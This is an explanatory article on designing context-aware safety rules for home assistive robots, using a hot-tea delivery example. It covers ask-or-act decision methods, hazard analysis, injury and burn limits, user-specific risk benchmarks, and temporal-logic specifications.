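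Finally, a safety filter simulates the robot's next movements and replaces any command that would bring it too near a forbidden state. Feng and colleagues tested this in simulation, with perfect position estimates and noise-free sensors, running five trials per instruction in 12 indoor and outdoor scenes. The robot obeyed the spoken rule in every trial with forbidden zones, buffer distances or "don't go beneath" rules, and in 93% of trials with speed rules. A version that only avoided collisions obeyed the speed rules in 17% of trials. Two instructions expressed an intention, like the one about stairs. In the ten trials with these instructions, the robot never broke the rule but reached its goal only six times. Two of the failures came from marking too much space as forbidden, and two from the filter overriding the planner until time ran out.

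Feng and colleagues also tested the language step by itself. GPT-4o produced the correct constraint in 52 of 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other eight. They then told a small wheeled robot in a cluttered office not to go under a standing desk. The robot went round the desk, while the collision-only version tried to take the short cut underneath.

These results show that a robot can obey a spoken rule in a fairly still room, but they are weaker evidence that the numbers in the rule are safe. A user who says "keep 0.25 metres from cars" supplies the buffer, but one who says "stay away from chairs" leaves the language model to choose it, and a robot that keeps to too small a buffer still counts as obeying the rule. Feng and colleagues assume a static environment and warn that delays in perception and filtering matter when an obstacle, such as a toddler, suddenly appears. Their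 form also has no field for a condition such as "while carrying a hot drink". They say engineers can add fields, and the tea example would need this one. They leave manipulation, including fragile objects and limits on force, to future work.

### When to act and when to ask

Whether eight requests for clarification in 60 attempts is too many depends on what would have happened without them. A robot therefore needs a rule for how confident it must be before it acts. A language model's confidence is a poor guide by itself, because it can be high even when the answer is wrong. Confidence is *calibrated* if it matches how often the model is right. For example, of the instructions a calibrated model rates 90% likely to be clear, about 90% are clear.

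Ren and colleagues, at Princeton and Google DeepMind, brought a statistical method called *conformal prediction* to this problem. Their example is "place the bowl in the microwave", said in a kitchen with a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model proposes up to four next steps, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option x a confidence f(x). Beforehand, people label the correct option in N example situations. Each example receives the score 1 − f(correct option), which is high when the model had little confidence in the right answer. If the robot may fail in a share ε of cases, the cut-off q is the score at position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ when the scores are in ascending order. With 400 examples and ε = 0.15, that is the 341st. (Ren and colleagues adjust ε slightly so that they can reuse one set of examples.)

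In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with f(x) ≥ 1 − q. It acts if only one option remains and otherwise asks the resident. Suppose q is 0.8 and the model assigns 0.55 to "table", 0.30 to "hand" and 0.10 to "counter". The robot keeps the first two and asks the resident whether she wants the tea on the table or in her hand. The set of options contains the right one with probability at least 1 − ε, even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated. With a worse model, the sets are larger and the robot asks more questions.

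In trials with a mobile robot in an office kitchen, the target was 85%. The plan was right in 87% of trials, and the robot asked for help in 67%. Without help, the plan was right in 62%. The robot completed only 76% of the tasks because the guarantee covers the choice of a step and assumes that the robot can carry it out. The guarantee also assumes that the model receives a correct description of the objects, that people answer faithfully and that new situations resemble the labelled ones. If the description leaves out a toddler, the calculation is no longer valid, but the robot's confidence doesn't fall.

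The guarantee also counts all errors equally, whether the robot fetches the wrong soda or microwaves the metal bowl. A 15% error rate might therefore be tolerable or disastrous, depending on which errors it includes.

### CATWAY's prices for errors

Derner's method, CATWAY, gives each kind of error its own cost. It distinguishes four conditions: an instruction may be clear, ambiguous, infeasible because the robot lacks an object or ability, or unsafe because it breaks a safety rule or comes from somebody without authority. The robot can execute the instruction, ask about it or refuse. Derner chose these losses:

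| Robot's action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The robot takes the action with the lowest expected loss. If p is the probability of each condition, it executes when

p(clear) > 5 × p(ambiguous) + 2 × p(infeasible) + 18 × p(unsafe),

refuses when 4 × p(infeasible) + 5 × p(unsafe) > 3, and asks otherwise. Suppose a request for tea is 93% likely to be clear, 2% ambiguous, 1% infeasible and 4% unsafe. The right-hand side of the first rule is 0.84, so the robot brings the tea. If one percentage point moves from clear to unsafe, the right-hand side becomes 1.02 and the robot asks.

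Such a small margin requires accurate probabilities. CATWAY has a language model classify the instruction ten times and also score its ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. A logistic regression, fitted to 432 labelled household instructions, combines the vote and the scores into probabilities. The vote alone was too coarse because all ten answers agreed on 74% to 98% of instructions, depending on the model and its settings. A single fitted parameter then determined the outcome for every unanimous "clear" vote. For two of the six model configurations, a robot relying on votes alone would have asked about every clear instruction in the tests.

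Derner tested CATWAY on three small models, each with and without a short reasoning step. On 441 new household instructions, CATWAY's average loss was 0.28, against 0.57 for a prompt that told the model the costs and 0.83 for one that only asked it to choose an action. CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions across the household set and two new settings, an assembly cell and indoor robot delivery, even when a scripted person replied to a question with "Yes, exactly as I said. Go ahead."

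That record sets CATWAY apart less than it seems to, because the simple prompt executed only one unsafe instruction in 852 decisions and a conformal rule adapted from Ren and colleagues executed none. Outside the household set, the conformal rule's average loss also did not differ significantly from CATWAY's. CATWAY's clearest gain was on household instructions, but it needed 11 model answers per decision instead of one.

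The tests also used only text, and no robot carried out a plan. The model read the safety rules and a list of the people present, so the tests did not cover cases where a camera misses a toddler. Derner points out that an AI assistant from the same family as one of the tested models drafted many of the test items, and that he was the only person who checked them.

### The price of a question

CATWAY asked questions about 29% of the household test instructions and executed 72% of the clear ones. With the simple prompt, the figures were 23% and 92%. Some of CATWAY's questions were warranted, since about a fifth of the instructions were ambiguous, but a resident would still have more than a quarter of her clear requests questioned or refused. In one experiment, Ren and colleagues' robot asked for help even more often, at least once in 92% of trials, while sorting toy food in several steps.

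*PACT* (2026), on robots that ask questions while they help with a task, offers a formula for the nuisance:

utility = accuracy / (1 + questions per step).

A robot that is right 95% of the time and asks one question per step scores 0.475, whereas one that never asks and is right 60% of the time scores 0.60. Some people might also prefer the second robot for tidying up, but the score is a poor guide for handling hot tea, because a scald lowers it no more than a misplaced cushion does.

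Derner's losses handle this better because they assign a number to how bad each outcome is, though somebody still has to choose the numbers. If an instruction can only be clear or unsafe, a loss of 20 for an unsafe action means the robot should ask once the probability of danger reaches about 5%. With a loss of 100, it should ask from about 1%. The higher loss may suit a home with a toddler, because a toddler's injuries may be more severe. Derner's results in the two new settings changed little when he varied this loss between 5 and 100, but he did not ask any users what losses they would choose.

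Too many questions can also make the answers less reliable. A resident who has said "yes" to many pointless questions may start saying it without listening, and both methods rely on her reply. Derner suggests monitoring how often people confirm an instruction unchanged, since a rising rate indicates that the robot is asking too many questions.

The robot should ask "table or hand?" before it pours, when the question delays the resident by only a few seconds. If it waits until it is halfway across the room, it will stand holding a hot mug while the toddler approaches at 1.5 metres per second. It could skip the question by reusing yesterday's answer, but if that answer was "hand" and the resident's tremor is worse this morning, it should ask again.

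## How does the risk change with the person?

Suppose a robot spills tea in one of every 1,000 handovers to people with steady hands, and in one of every 50 to a resident with a tremor. The robot, the mug and the tea are the same in both cases, so a test of the robot alone would not reveal the difference. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) define safety as the capacity to keep physical risk within limits specific to the task and the user. They want makers to state, with any safety claim, who the intended users are and what kinds of contact the robot may have with them. To do so, a maker would have to replace a claim like "safe for the home" with one like "safe for handing hot drinks to adults with a steady grip".

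Under ISO 12100, the machinery standard behind the procedure in ISO 13482, the probability of a harm depends on the person's exposure to the hazard, the chance of a hazardous event and the person's chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the tea,

H = n × p × (1 − a),

where H is the expected number of scalds a year, n is the number of deliveries, p is the chance that a delivery ends in a spill, and a is the chance that the person escapes the tea. Severity needs a separate estimate, because H counts a splash on the wrist and a soaked lap equally.

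Suppose a robot delivers a mug of tea three times a day, or 1,095 times a year. Using invented rates, if a steady-handed adult has a spill in one delivery out of 1,000, she has about one spill a year. If she avoids the tea seven times out of ten, she is scalded about once every three years. A resident with a tremor who has a spill in one delivery out of 50 has about 22 spills a year. If she is slow to move and avoids the tea only three times out of ten, she is scalded about 15 times a year. The tremor multiplies the risk by 20 and the slower escape by a further 2.3, so the maker should start by changing how the robot delivers the mug, which would help this resident much more than an earlier warning.

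Other characteristics act on other factors. The table gives plausible effects for the tea delivery.

| | Severity | Exposure | Hazardous event | Avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toddler | A mugful covers more of a small body | She follows the robot around | She grabs the mug | She doesn't understand a warning |
| Frailty | Skin is thinner and a fall may break a hip | The resident relies on the robot for more drinks | A weak grip lets the mug slip | She can't get up quickly |
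| Poor sight | Little change | Little change | She misses the handle | She doesn't see the mug tipping |
| Hearing loss | Little change | Little change | She misses "ready?" and takes hold too soon | She doesn't hear an alarm |
| Dementia | She may not report a burn | She forgets the last cup and orders another | She forgets that the tea is hot | She may react late |
| Milk allergy | From a rash to a blocked airway | Every drink that might contain milk | The robot picks the wrong carton | She may notice only after a sip |
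| New to the robot | Little change | She may keep her distance | She pulls before the robot is ready | She doesn't know how to stop it |
| Dog | Fur can hide a burn | It lies in the robot's path | It bumps the robot | It can run away, but may run the wrong way |

Familiarity can also raise the risk. Someone who has taken many mugs from the robot without trouble may reach for the next one without looking. Some characteristics also make others worse. Residents who can't hear the robot can usually see it coming, and those who can't see it can usually hear it, but those who can do neither may have no warning. Pagliarani and colleagues note that a fast, close approach can startle people, which matters if they are holding a full mug. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), residents wanted a robot to overtake them on the left, adjust its speed and give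 a signal. For a deaf resident, that signal would have to be a light, or a route that keeps the robot in view.

An allergy differs from the other characteristics because it turns something harmless into a hazard. Milk in tea endangers only the person who is allergic to it, and carrying the mug more slowly doesn't reduce the danger. The robot can't see an allergy, so somebody has to tell it.

### Finding the hazards

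A maker can reduce only the risks that somebody has thought of, so engineers check a design against prompts called *guide words*. HAZOP, a method from the chemical industry, applies words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to whatever flows into or out of a system. SHARD, a variant from the University of York, has six words better suited to software (Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2014, *Environmental Hazard Analysis*). The next table applies these six words to one step of the tea delivery, "release the mug".

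| Guide word | What goes wrong | Who is most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The gripper never opens | A confused resident who keeps tugging |
| Commission | The gripper opens although nobody has reached for the mug | Anyone below it, including the dog |
| Early | It opens before her fingers close | A resident with a tremor |
| Late | It opens only after she has pulled hard | A frail resident who may lose her balance |
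| Coarse error | It opens half a metre from her hand | A toddler on the floor |
| Subtle error | It opens in the right place with the mug slightly tilted | A resident with poor sight |

Published hazard tables for assistive robots contain many entries of this kind. One table covers a robot that helps people put on shoes and jackets. If the user forgets the command word, the task doesn't start, which the analysts class as an annoyance. If a television or radio interferes with the speech recognition, the robot behaves unexpectedly, which is a medium hazard. A user wandering into the path of the arm is a high hazard. The table also includes users who pick up the shoe because they think they are helping.

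These ratings apply only to the dressing task. The same analysts class the arrival of a second person as no hazard, because the robot pauses the dressing or never starts it. But if a robot holding tea pauses when a toddler arrives, the mug may be left within the child's reach. The analysts usually recommend comparing speech with gestures and other inputs, and asking the user if there is any doubt. However, a user who forgot the command word because of dementia may also be unable to answer.

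Dogramadzi and colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory applied SHARD to the design of a robot waiter in six sessions in 2011. SHARD's guide words exposed faults inside the robot, such as a weak grip that lets a cup slip. But the team ended up talking mostly about what the robot might encounter in the room. If the robot crosses the room too fast, the harm depends on whether it hits a chair or a child, and none of the guide words prompted the team to ask which was there.

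The team therefore proposed *environmental survey hazard analysis*, which starts with the surroundings. Analysts list background features such as floor surfaces and lighting, then obstacles by shape, then *agents*, which are things that move with a purpose. Agents include automatic machines, other robots, animals and humans. For each item, the analysts ask how the robot will interact with it, how the interaction could fail and what would reduce the harm. A trial group noted that the robot could slip on liquid on the floor and fall over, and recommended travelling slowly and adding a sensor to detect irregularities in the floor.

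This method makes the dog hard to overlook because it gives animals their own class. However, it puts all humans in a single class, so it doesn't prompt an analyst to consider the toddler separately from her grandmother. The trials were also small. Four people tried the method on the robot waiter for less than two hours and needed help from the method's inventors. For a robot that guides older people around a care home, a student listed the surroundings by brainstorming. Dogramadzi and colleagues consider brainstorming insufficient for a commercial product unless somebody also surveys the site.

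The waiter study also shows how an assumption can exclude a hazard before the analysis begins. The team listed "at home" as a possible setting, but assumed that every drink would be in a lidded cup or a plastic bottle and that hot drinks would need no special handling. Anyone who reused the results for an open mug of tea would be relying on a hazard list made without considering burns.

Kronreif's *Methodology of safe HRI*, written for SRS, a European project on a home robot for older people, uses a matrix instead. It lists the robot's functions down the side and typical hazards across the top, and analysts mark each combination that could occur. The hazards include allergic reactions, mental overload of the user and handing over a wrong, hazardous object. Pets are listed under the operating environment, with moisture and electromagnetic noise, so an analyst might consider how a dog could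 disturb the robot but overlook injuries to the dog, such as burns.

Kronreif then ranks the hazards by multiplying a number for severity by a number for probability. On scales of 1 to 4, for example, a frequent nuisance (1 × 4) and a rare catastrophe (4 × 1) can both score 4. When scores are similar, he advises dealing with the more severe hazard first. A single score per hazard also hides differences between users, so the maker should repeat the ranking for each kind of person likely to be at home.

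Analysts use *system-theoretic process analysis*, which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at MIT, to look for accidents, particularly those in which every part works as designed. They name the losses they want to prevent, such as a scald. They then diagram everything that controls something else, including the people, with the commands each can give and the feedback each receives. For every command, they ask when it would be unsafe to give it, withhold it, give it at the wrong time, stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, they look for reasons why a person or software might do any of these unsafe things.

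In the tea handover, the software may open the gripper when it senses a pull on the mug, because a pull usually means that someone has taken hold. A tremor also pulls on the mug, so the gripper opens and the mug falls, even though the force sensor and gripper both work correctly. SHARD's guide word "early" would uncover the same event, but the system-theoretic analysis leads more directly to the cause: the software treats any pull as a grasp. The maker could require a steady pull for half a second, though a resident with a strong tremor might never produce one.

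None of these methods can guarantee a complete list of hazards. Dogramadzi and colleagues say this is true of hazard identification in general, because nobody can set bounds on everything a system will encounter during its working life.

### Force and heat

Many limits on contact with the robot itself come from ISO/TS 15066, parts of which are now in ISO 10218. Its pressure limits are based on tests at the University of Mainz, in which 100 healthy adults indicated when pressure on 29 points of the body began to hurt. For a sustained squeeze, the 2016 text allows 140 newtons on the chest and 65 on the face. It covers workplaces and gives no separate limits for children or frail older people.

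Pagliarani and colleagues express such a limit as a margin,

ρ = 1 − F / F_max,

where F is the contact force and F_max the highest force allowed for this person and situation. The margin is positive if the contact stays within the limit. If the arm presses on a healthy adult's chest with 105 newtons, the margin is 0.25. If a frail resident's limit were 70 newtons, an invented figure, the margin for the same push would be −0.5. The formula is simple, and the difficulty lies in finding F_max for her. The authors mention an extreme case, contact near the head or airway of a premature infant, and say it requires evidence specific to that vulnerability.

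Several factors besides force matter in a collision. *Experimental Comparison of Biofidel Measuring Devices* lists the speed at impact, the mass of the robot part, the shape and hardness of the surface, and how quickly the robot detects the contact and brakes. Factors on the person's side also matter, including which part of the body the robot hits.

Children can also be injured in different places from adults. Paez-Granados and Billard (2022), in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, drove a service robot into adult and child dummies at 3.1 metres per second. For children, they estimated a 50% risk of serious chest injury, 20% for the neck and 14% for the head. For adults, the main risk was a broken shin, at 33%. Both groups also risked severe head injuries from falling to the ground. Keeping the relative speed under 1.5 metres per second was one way to bring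 the impact risks below 5%.

The tea robot in the previous section moves at 0.3 metres per second and the toddler runs at 1.5, so in a head-on collision their relative speed is 1.8 metres per second. Stopping the robot reduces this only to 1.5, because the toddler is still running. The maker can also soften the robot's surface and round its edges, which helps even when the robot has no time to react. The crash tests concern serious injury and the Mainz tests concern the onset of pain, so neither can replace the other.

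Heat needs a separate analysis, as Pagliarani and colleagues point out. A burn depends mainly on how hot the skin gets and for how long. Moritz and Henriques, who studied burns on pigs and human volunteers in the 1940s, found that skin held at 44 °C took about six hours to burn, while at 60 °C about five seconds were enough. Henriques described the damage as

Ω = A ∫ e^(−E / (R_g T(t))) dt,

where T(t) is the absolute temperature of the deepest layer of the outer skin at time t, R_g is the gas constant, and A and E are constants fitted to the experiments. The damage becomes irreversible when Ω reaches 1. Between about 44 and 51 °C, each extra degree roughly doubles the rate of damage. Cooling the skin by two degrees in this range therefore helps more than halving the contact time.

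Toddlers and many older people have thinner skin, so heat reaches the deeper layers sooner. A soaked sleeve also raises the risk by holding hot tea against the arm. ISO 13732-1 gives burn thresholds for touching hot surfaces, which a maker could use for the outside of the mug, but it does not give a safe serving temperature for tea that may spill on someone. To set one, the maker would need data on how thin skin burns under wet clothing, and might have to combine clinical records with a model of how spilled tea cools. Neither the Mainz limits nor the crash tests show what a dog can withstand.

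### In the hand or on the table

If the robot hands over the mug, the requirement might be "let go only when the resident has a secure hold", which applies for a few seconds. If the robot puts the mug on a table instead, it has to find a flat, clear surface and set the mug down away from the edge, within the resident's reach and out of reach of any child or dog. It no longer has to judge her grip, but the placement requirement applies for as long as the tea is hot enough to scald.

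Putting the mug on the table spares the resident a difficult handover but greatly increases the toddler's exposure. If the tea starts at 80 °C in a 20 °C room and cools with a time constant of 45 minutes, it takes about 31 minutes to reach 50 °C, the invented limit from the first section. Over 1,095 deliveries, mugs hotter than that stand on the table for about 570 hours a year. Five-second handovers would total about an hour and a half a year. If the toddler visits one day a week, she is in the home with a hot, unattended mug for about 80 hours a year.

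The resident still has to lift the mug herself. If she uses both hands and a mug with two handles, she might spill once in 200 lifts, or about five times a year instead of 22. A maker that recorded zero spills because the robot had already let go would be measuring the robot's performance and ignoring the resident's safety. Kronreif's robot passes objects to the user only on its tray, never with its arm. This avoids planned contact with the arm, but the resident still lifts the mug with a shaking hand, and the robot must not move until she has finished.

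When the toddler visits, a high shelf would keep the mug out of her reach. But a resident with a tremor would have to lift hot tea down from shoulder height, which may be riskier than taking it from the gripper. The maker could instead have the robot let the tea cool to 50 °C before serving it. A resident who has drunk hot tea all her life may well object that she is an adult and will accept the risk.

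If a woman with a tremor asks for hotter tea when she is alone, she has a good case for getting it. Adults accept the risk of burning themselves whenever they cook, and a tremor doesn't make someone incapable of judging that risk. The robot can respect her choice and still reduce the harm by filling the mug halfway and putting a lid on it. If a toddler is present, her consent doesn't cover the risk to the child, so the hotter tea would have to wait until the child has gone. If she has dementia, it may be unclear whether she can weigh the risk, and the robot can't settle that, so the specification should define who may relax a rule.

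### Mistaken identity

A limit chosen for one person works only if the robot applies it to that person. If the robot mistakes a resident with shaky hands for her steady-handed neighbour, it hands her a full mug, which can scald somebody. The opposite mistake means the neighbour has to pick up her tea from the table, which takes a few seconds. The robot should therefore require more evidence to relax a restriction than to impose one.

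A common answer is to default to the most vulnerable person who may be present. But the toddler is most at risk from a mug on the table and the resident from a mug in the hand, so no single person is the most vulnerable to everything. A more exact rule is to allow only actions that are safe for everyone plausibly there:

allowed actions = ⋂ A_i, for every person i with P(i) ≥ δ,

where A_i is the set of actions that are safe for person i, P(i) is the probability that this person is present, and δ is a small cut-off. With δ at 1%, a 5% chance that the shape behind the sofa is the toddler is enough to rule out the low table. If no way of delivering the tea remains, the robot keeps it in the kitchen.

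Such a robot may almost never deliver hot tea. Pagliarani and colleagues recognise the problem, since a robot that only avoids contact may stop or withdraw so often that nobody can work with it. They propose that the robot take an action only if even a pessimistic estimate of the action's safety margin is positive, and otherwise use a predefined fallback. At a 5% level, the real margin should fall below the estimate in no more than 5% of validation trials. They also want trials to check whether unnecessary caution decreases as the robot becomes more certain. For example, the tea robot could look behind the sofa, find only a cushion and continue its delivery.

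Recognising people better usually means collecting more information about them. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) describes both privacy and safety as essential in these settings. The two often conflict less than expected, because the robot rarely needs a diagnosis. It can store "put hot drinks on the table" without storing "Parkinson's disease", and it can treat any moving object below a certain height as a possible child without recognising a face. A visitor could still guess something about a person from the robot's behaviour, and an allergy rule is hard to disguise.

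Stereotyping is a related danger. A robot that assumes everyone over 80 has a tremor will annoy many people with steady hands and miss a 40-year-old whose hands shake. It would do better to measure the ability that matters, for example by sensing how much an empty mug shakes when the person takes it. Counting spills would be slower, because a resident who spills one mug in 50 has a 36% chance of completing 50 practice handovers with cold water without a spill. A person's tremor may also change from one morning to the next, so even a good measurement can go out of date.

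### The same request from different people

Several recent benchmarks test whether language models take the user into account. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (Kim et al., 2025) introduces U-SafeBench, which uses 157 user profiles covering medical conditions and criminal records. Each of its 1,507 harmful items pairs a profile with a request that would be harmless from most people but is risky from that user, such as a pregnant user's request to buy beer. Another 429 items pair similar requests with users such as a healthy adult, whom the model should help. The safety score is the share of harmful items that the model refuses.

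The 18 models refused 18.6% of the harmful items on average and helped with 81.6% of the harmless ones. When the danger was to physical health, they refused only 10.3%. They also scored much lower when acting as an agent, for example by making a purchase (9.9%), than when answering questions (43.1%). Telling the models to work out what to avoid for the user before responding raised the average for 15 of them from 21.3% to 28.0%. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rose from 63.8% to 83.5%, but some models got worse. All of the models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence of what a robot's language model would do today.

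The scoring also has problems. In and colleagues count it as unsafe to help a person with depression buy the ingredients for a margarita. The drink might make the depression worse, but many adults with depression can decide for themselves whether to drink, and a robot that refused would be restricting them because of their diagnosis. The benchmark also rewards only refusal, whereas the tea robot should usually bring the tea in a different way. *PSG-Agent* (2025) comes closer to this. It extracts a profile from the user's request and chat history, estimates the risk on a scale of 0 to 100, and then allows the request, allows it with safeguards, offers an alternative or refuses. However, it infers personal facts that the user may never have meant to disclose.

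*Safe for Whom?* (2025) rates the safety of advice on a seven-point scale. In two case studies, evaluators who knew nothing about the user gave the advice a 5 ("safe"), but its score for the specific user was 2 or 3. Two selected cases can't show how often this happens, but they illustrate how a general safety test can pass advice that is bad for the person who receives it.

More information about the user can also make a model less safe. According to *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026), remembered personal details can lead a dialogue agent to treat a harmful request as legitimate. A home robot might agree to leave pills and bleach beside a resident's chair because it remembers that she was a nurse, even though a toddler is visiting that afternoon. As a safeguard, the robot could use remembered facts to add restrictions automatically, but require fresh evidence before using them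 to remove any.

All of this work concerns text or software agents, so it doesn't show whether a robot would detect a tremor through its camera or slow its arm. *GuardianBench* (2026) is closer to a home robot because it uses scenes in kitchens, bathrooms and other rooms, but it keeps the scene fixed and varies the instruction. To test the tea example, one would keep both the scene and the instruction "bring the tea" fixed and change only the person in the chair.

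### Robots that people switch off

Every restriction also tests people's patience. Menon, in *Considering human/machine interactions*, argues that an assistive robot needs *social credibility*, meaning that it follows the social norms of the home, such as not interrupting too often or coming too close. If it loses that credibility, people ignore it or switch it off, and then its safety functions stop working too. Menon is thinking mainly of robots that warn people and leave them to act. An alert that the oven is on achieves nothing if the resident has stopped listening. She cites a study of drivers who wanted to be able to turn off an irritating speed warning even though they agreed that it was useful.

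The University of York's *Assuring safety and social credibility* describes a small preliminary study in which 30 people worked on puzzles while a robot interrupted them to report hazards. The robot was polite to some participants and deliberately broke social norms with others. Participants tended to be readier to believe a robot they considered socially intelligent, and less inclined to check its warning against their own experience. The researchers expected no statistically significant differences at this stage and report only trends. Readiness to believe a robot isn't always good for safety, because a polite robot can be wrong about a hazard.

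Menon's remedy is a *disengagement threshold*. When the robot's credibility falls below it, the robot drops or delays alerts that aren't critical to safety, lowers its volume or approaches more slowly. Her examples of interruptions to drop include offers of food or drink. Dropping these is sensible for most people, but a resident who forgets to drink may need them more than a reminder about the oven, so the list of critical alerts should also depend on the person.

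The maker also has to consider how the resident will get her tea without the robot. Suppose she gets tired of lukewarm tea and repeated questions, switches the robot off and carries her own mug from the kitchen. If she spills on one trip in 20, she will have about 55 spills a year, compared with 22 when the robot handed her the mug and five when it put it on the table. A stricter rule might therefore leave her with more burns, even if it looks safer in the maker's risk assessment.

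## How is a safety rule for a task written so that a machine can check it?

The makers of the tea robot now have distances, temperatures and a list of who is at risk from what. They still have to turn these into rules that a program can check without asking anyone what the words mean. The simplest rules of this kind belong to a single action. A *precondition* has to be true before the action starts, an *invariant* has to stay true while it is under way, and a *postcondition* has to be true when it ends. For the action "put the mug on the table", with invented numbers, they might be:

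| Kind of rule | Rule |
|---|---|
| Precondition | The table is flat and clear, and no child can reach it |
| Invariant | The mug tilts by less than 10° |
| Postcondition | The mug stands at least 10 cm from the edge, and the gripper is empty |

Planning software can also use such conditions to put actions in order. If "carry the mug past a child" has the precondition "the lid is on", the planner looks for an action with that postcondition, such as "fit the lid", and schedules it first.

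However, these rules stop applying once the action ends. The robot can meet every condition, and a toddler who arrives five minutes later can still pull the mug over. To cover the whole time the tea stays hot, engineers need rules about sequences of events, which they often write in temporal logic.

### Always, eventually and until

Linear temporal logic (LTL) represents what happens as a sequence of moments called a *trace*. At each moment, every basic statement, such as "the lid is on", is either true or false. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definitions of "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". Engineers often add a weak form of "until".

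| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G p (always) | p is true now and at every later moment | The gripper never squeezes a hand |
| F p (eventually) | p is true now or at some later moment | The tea arrives |
| X p (next) | p is true at the next moment | After a stop command, the wheels are still |
| p U q (until) | q becomes true at some moment, and p stays true until then | The robot holds the mug until the resident has a secure grip, and she does take it |
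| p W q (weak until) | p stays true until q does, or forever if q never becomes true | The robot holds the mug until she takes it, however long that is |

With the ordinary signs ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), three rules for the tea delivery become:

Lid rule: G((hot ∧ child) → lid)

Distance rule: G((hot ∧ child) → d ≥ 2.3 m)

Spill rule: G(spill → (¬cross W dry))

Here *hot* means the tea is above 50 °C, *child* means a child is in the room, and d is the distance from the child to the mug. The 2.3 metres comes from the earlier calculation for a running toddler. In words, whenever the tea is hot and a child is in the room, the lid must be on and the mug must be at least 2.3 metres from the child. After a spill, the robot must not cross the wet area until a check shows that it is dry.

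The lid rule and the distance rule still apply when the mug is on the table because, unlike the one-metre rule in the first section, they don't mention the gripper. But the toddler can now break the distance rule by walking up to the mug while the robot does nothing, so engineers have to state what they assume about people. According to *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction*, a survey of formal methods for robots that work with people, a guarantee no longer holds once somebody's behaviour violates these assumptions. An assumption may also stop being true as people get used to the robot.

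If the spill rule used U instead of W, it would also require the floor to be dry eventually, and a robot that stayed well away from a puddle nobody wiped up would break the rule. The spill also has to cancel any earlier record of *dry*, and only a new check of the same patch of floor should restore it. Otherwise, if the robot's memory still contains "dry" from that morning when the tea spills, the formula is satisfied at once and the robot may drive through. Safety Chip, a system that Tsai and colleagues discuss, tracks temporal rules while a robot acts.

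All three rules restrict the robot without requiring it to deliver anything, so a robot that never leaves its charger can obey them. The specification therefore also needs a rule that requires delivery, such as F delivered.

### How close the robot comes to breaking a rule

The formula F delivered sets no deadline, so tea that arrives next week satisfies it. *Signal temporal logic*, or STL, adds time limits, so F[0, 300] delivered means that the tea arrives within 300 seconds. STL also works with quantities that vary continuously, such as distance and temperature. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* reports that researchers have used STL to specify how robots should hand objects to people.

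STL also lets engineers calculate by how much a trace keeps or breaks a rule. This number is the *margin*, often called robustness. For d ≥ 2.3 m, the margin at one moment is d − 2.3. "Always" takes the smallest margin over the trace and "eventually" takes the largest. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. If the tea is hot and the child is present throughout, the margin of the distance rule is

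ρ = min over t of (d(t) − 2.3).

| Distances | Distance minus 2.3 m | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1, 2.6, 2.4 m | 0.8, 0.3, 0.1 m | +0.1 m |
| 3.1, 2.6, 2.1 m | 0.8, 0.3, −0.2 m | −0.2 m |

The robot keeps the rule by 10 centimetres if the mug's closest distance is 2.4 metres, and breaks it by 20 centimetres if that distance is 2.1 metres. In LTL, the result would be only "kept" or "broken". A planner can use this margin to choose the route that leaves more room, and the robot can slow down while the margin is shrinking but still positive.

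A margin of +0.1 metres is weak evidence of safety if the camera's estimate of the child's position can be off by 0.15 metres. The result also depends on how often the robot measures the distance. If the robot and the toddler approach each other at 1.8 metres per second and the robot takes a reading every half second, they can come 0.9 metres closer between readings.

The score for an "always" rule is the margin at the worst moment, so a brief breach of 20 centimetres gets the same −0.2 as one that lasts ten minutes. Engineers also have to put margins in different units on a common scale before combining them with "and", which takes the smaller number. Otherwise, a distance margin of 0.1 metres counts as smaller than a temperature margin of 5 °C merely because 0.1 is less than 5.

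### Where context enters a rule

The lid rule makes context a *condition* by requiring a lid if a child is present. This form is easy to read, but an "if … then" formula is true whenever its "if" part is false. So if the camera misses the toddler, the robot can carry an open mug past her and will still log that it obeyed the rule.

Context can also set a *parameter*. The distance rule could replace the fixed 2.3 metres with d_min(c), which depends on the context c and might be 2.3 metres for a toddler and 0.9 metres for a seated adult. Engineers can then change a number for one household without rewriting the formula, and the robot can use the largest value when it doesn't know who is there. But changing the number can't express a different kind of requirement, such as one for a milk allergy, which needs a rule about what is in the mug.

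The third possibility is an *exception* to a general rule. The lid rule then becomes

G(hot → (lid ∨ no_child)),

where *no_child* is true only after the robot has confirmed that no child is present. With perfect perception, this is the same as the original lid rule. With a real camera, the two differ whenever the robot isn't sure. The conditional version lets it leave the lid off, while the version with an exception makes it keep the lid on. The resident will get more lids than she needs, but that is a small price near a toddler.

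### A contract for each context

*CROME* (Mallozzi, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2020) makes context a separate part of every requirement. The designer gives each *goal* a name, a description, a context and an objective. The context is a logical formula about things like the place, the time of day or who is present. The designer can choose a ready-made pattern for the objective. This saves work and prevents mistakes, since even "visit three places repeatedly in a strict order" expands into an LTL formula with eight clauses.

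The CROME software turns each goal into a *contract* with two parts: assumptions about the surroundings and guarantees about the robot. The robot satisfies the contract if it keeps the guarantees whenever the assumptions are true. Each guarantee has the form

G(context → objective),

which is also the form of the lid rule. For the distance rule, an assumption might be that an adult will hold the toddler back once the robot has stopped. Anyone who reads the contract can then ask whether an adult will really be there.

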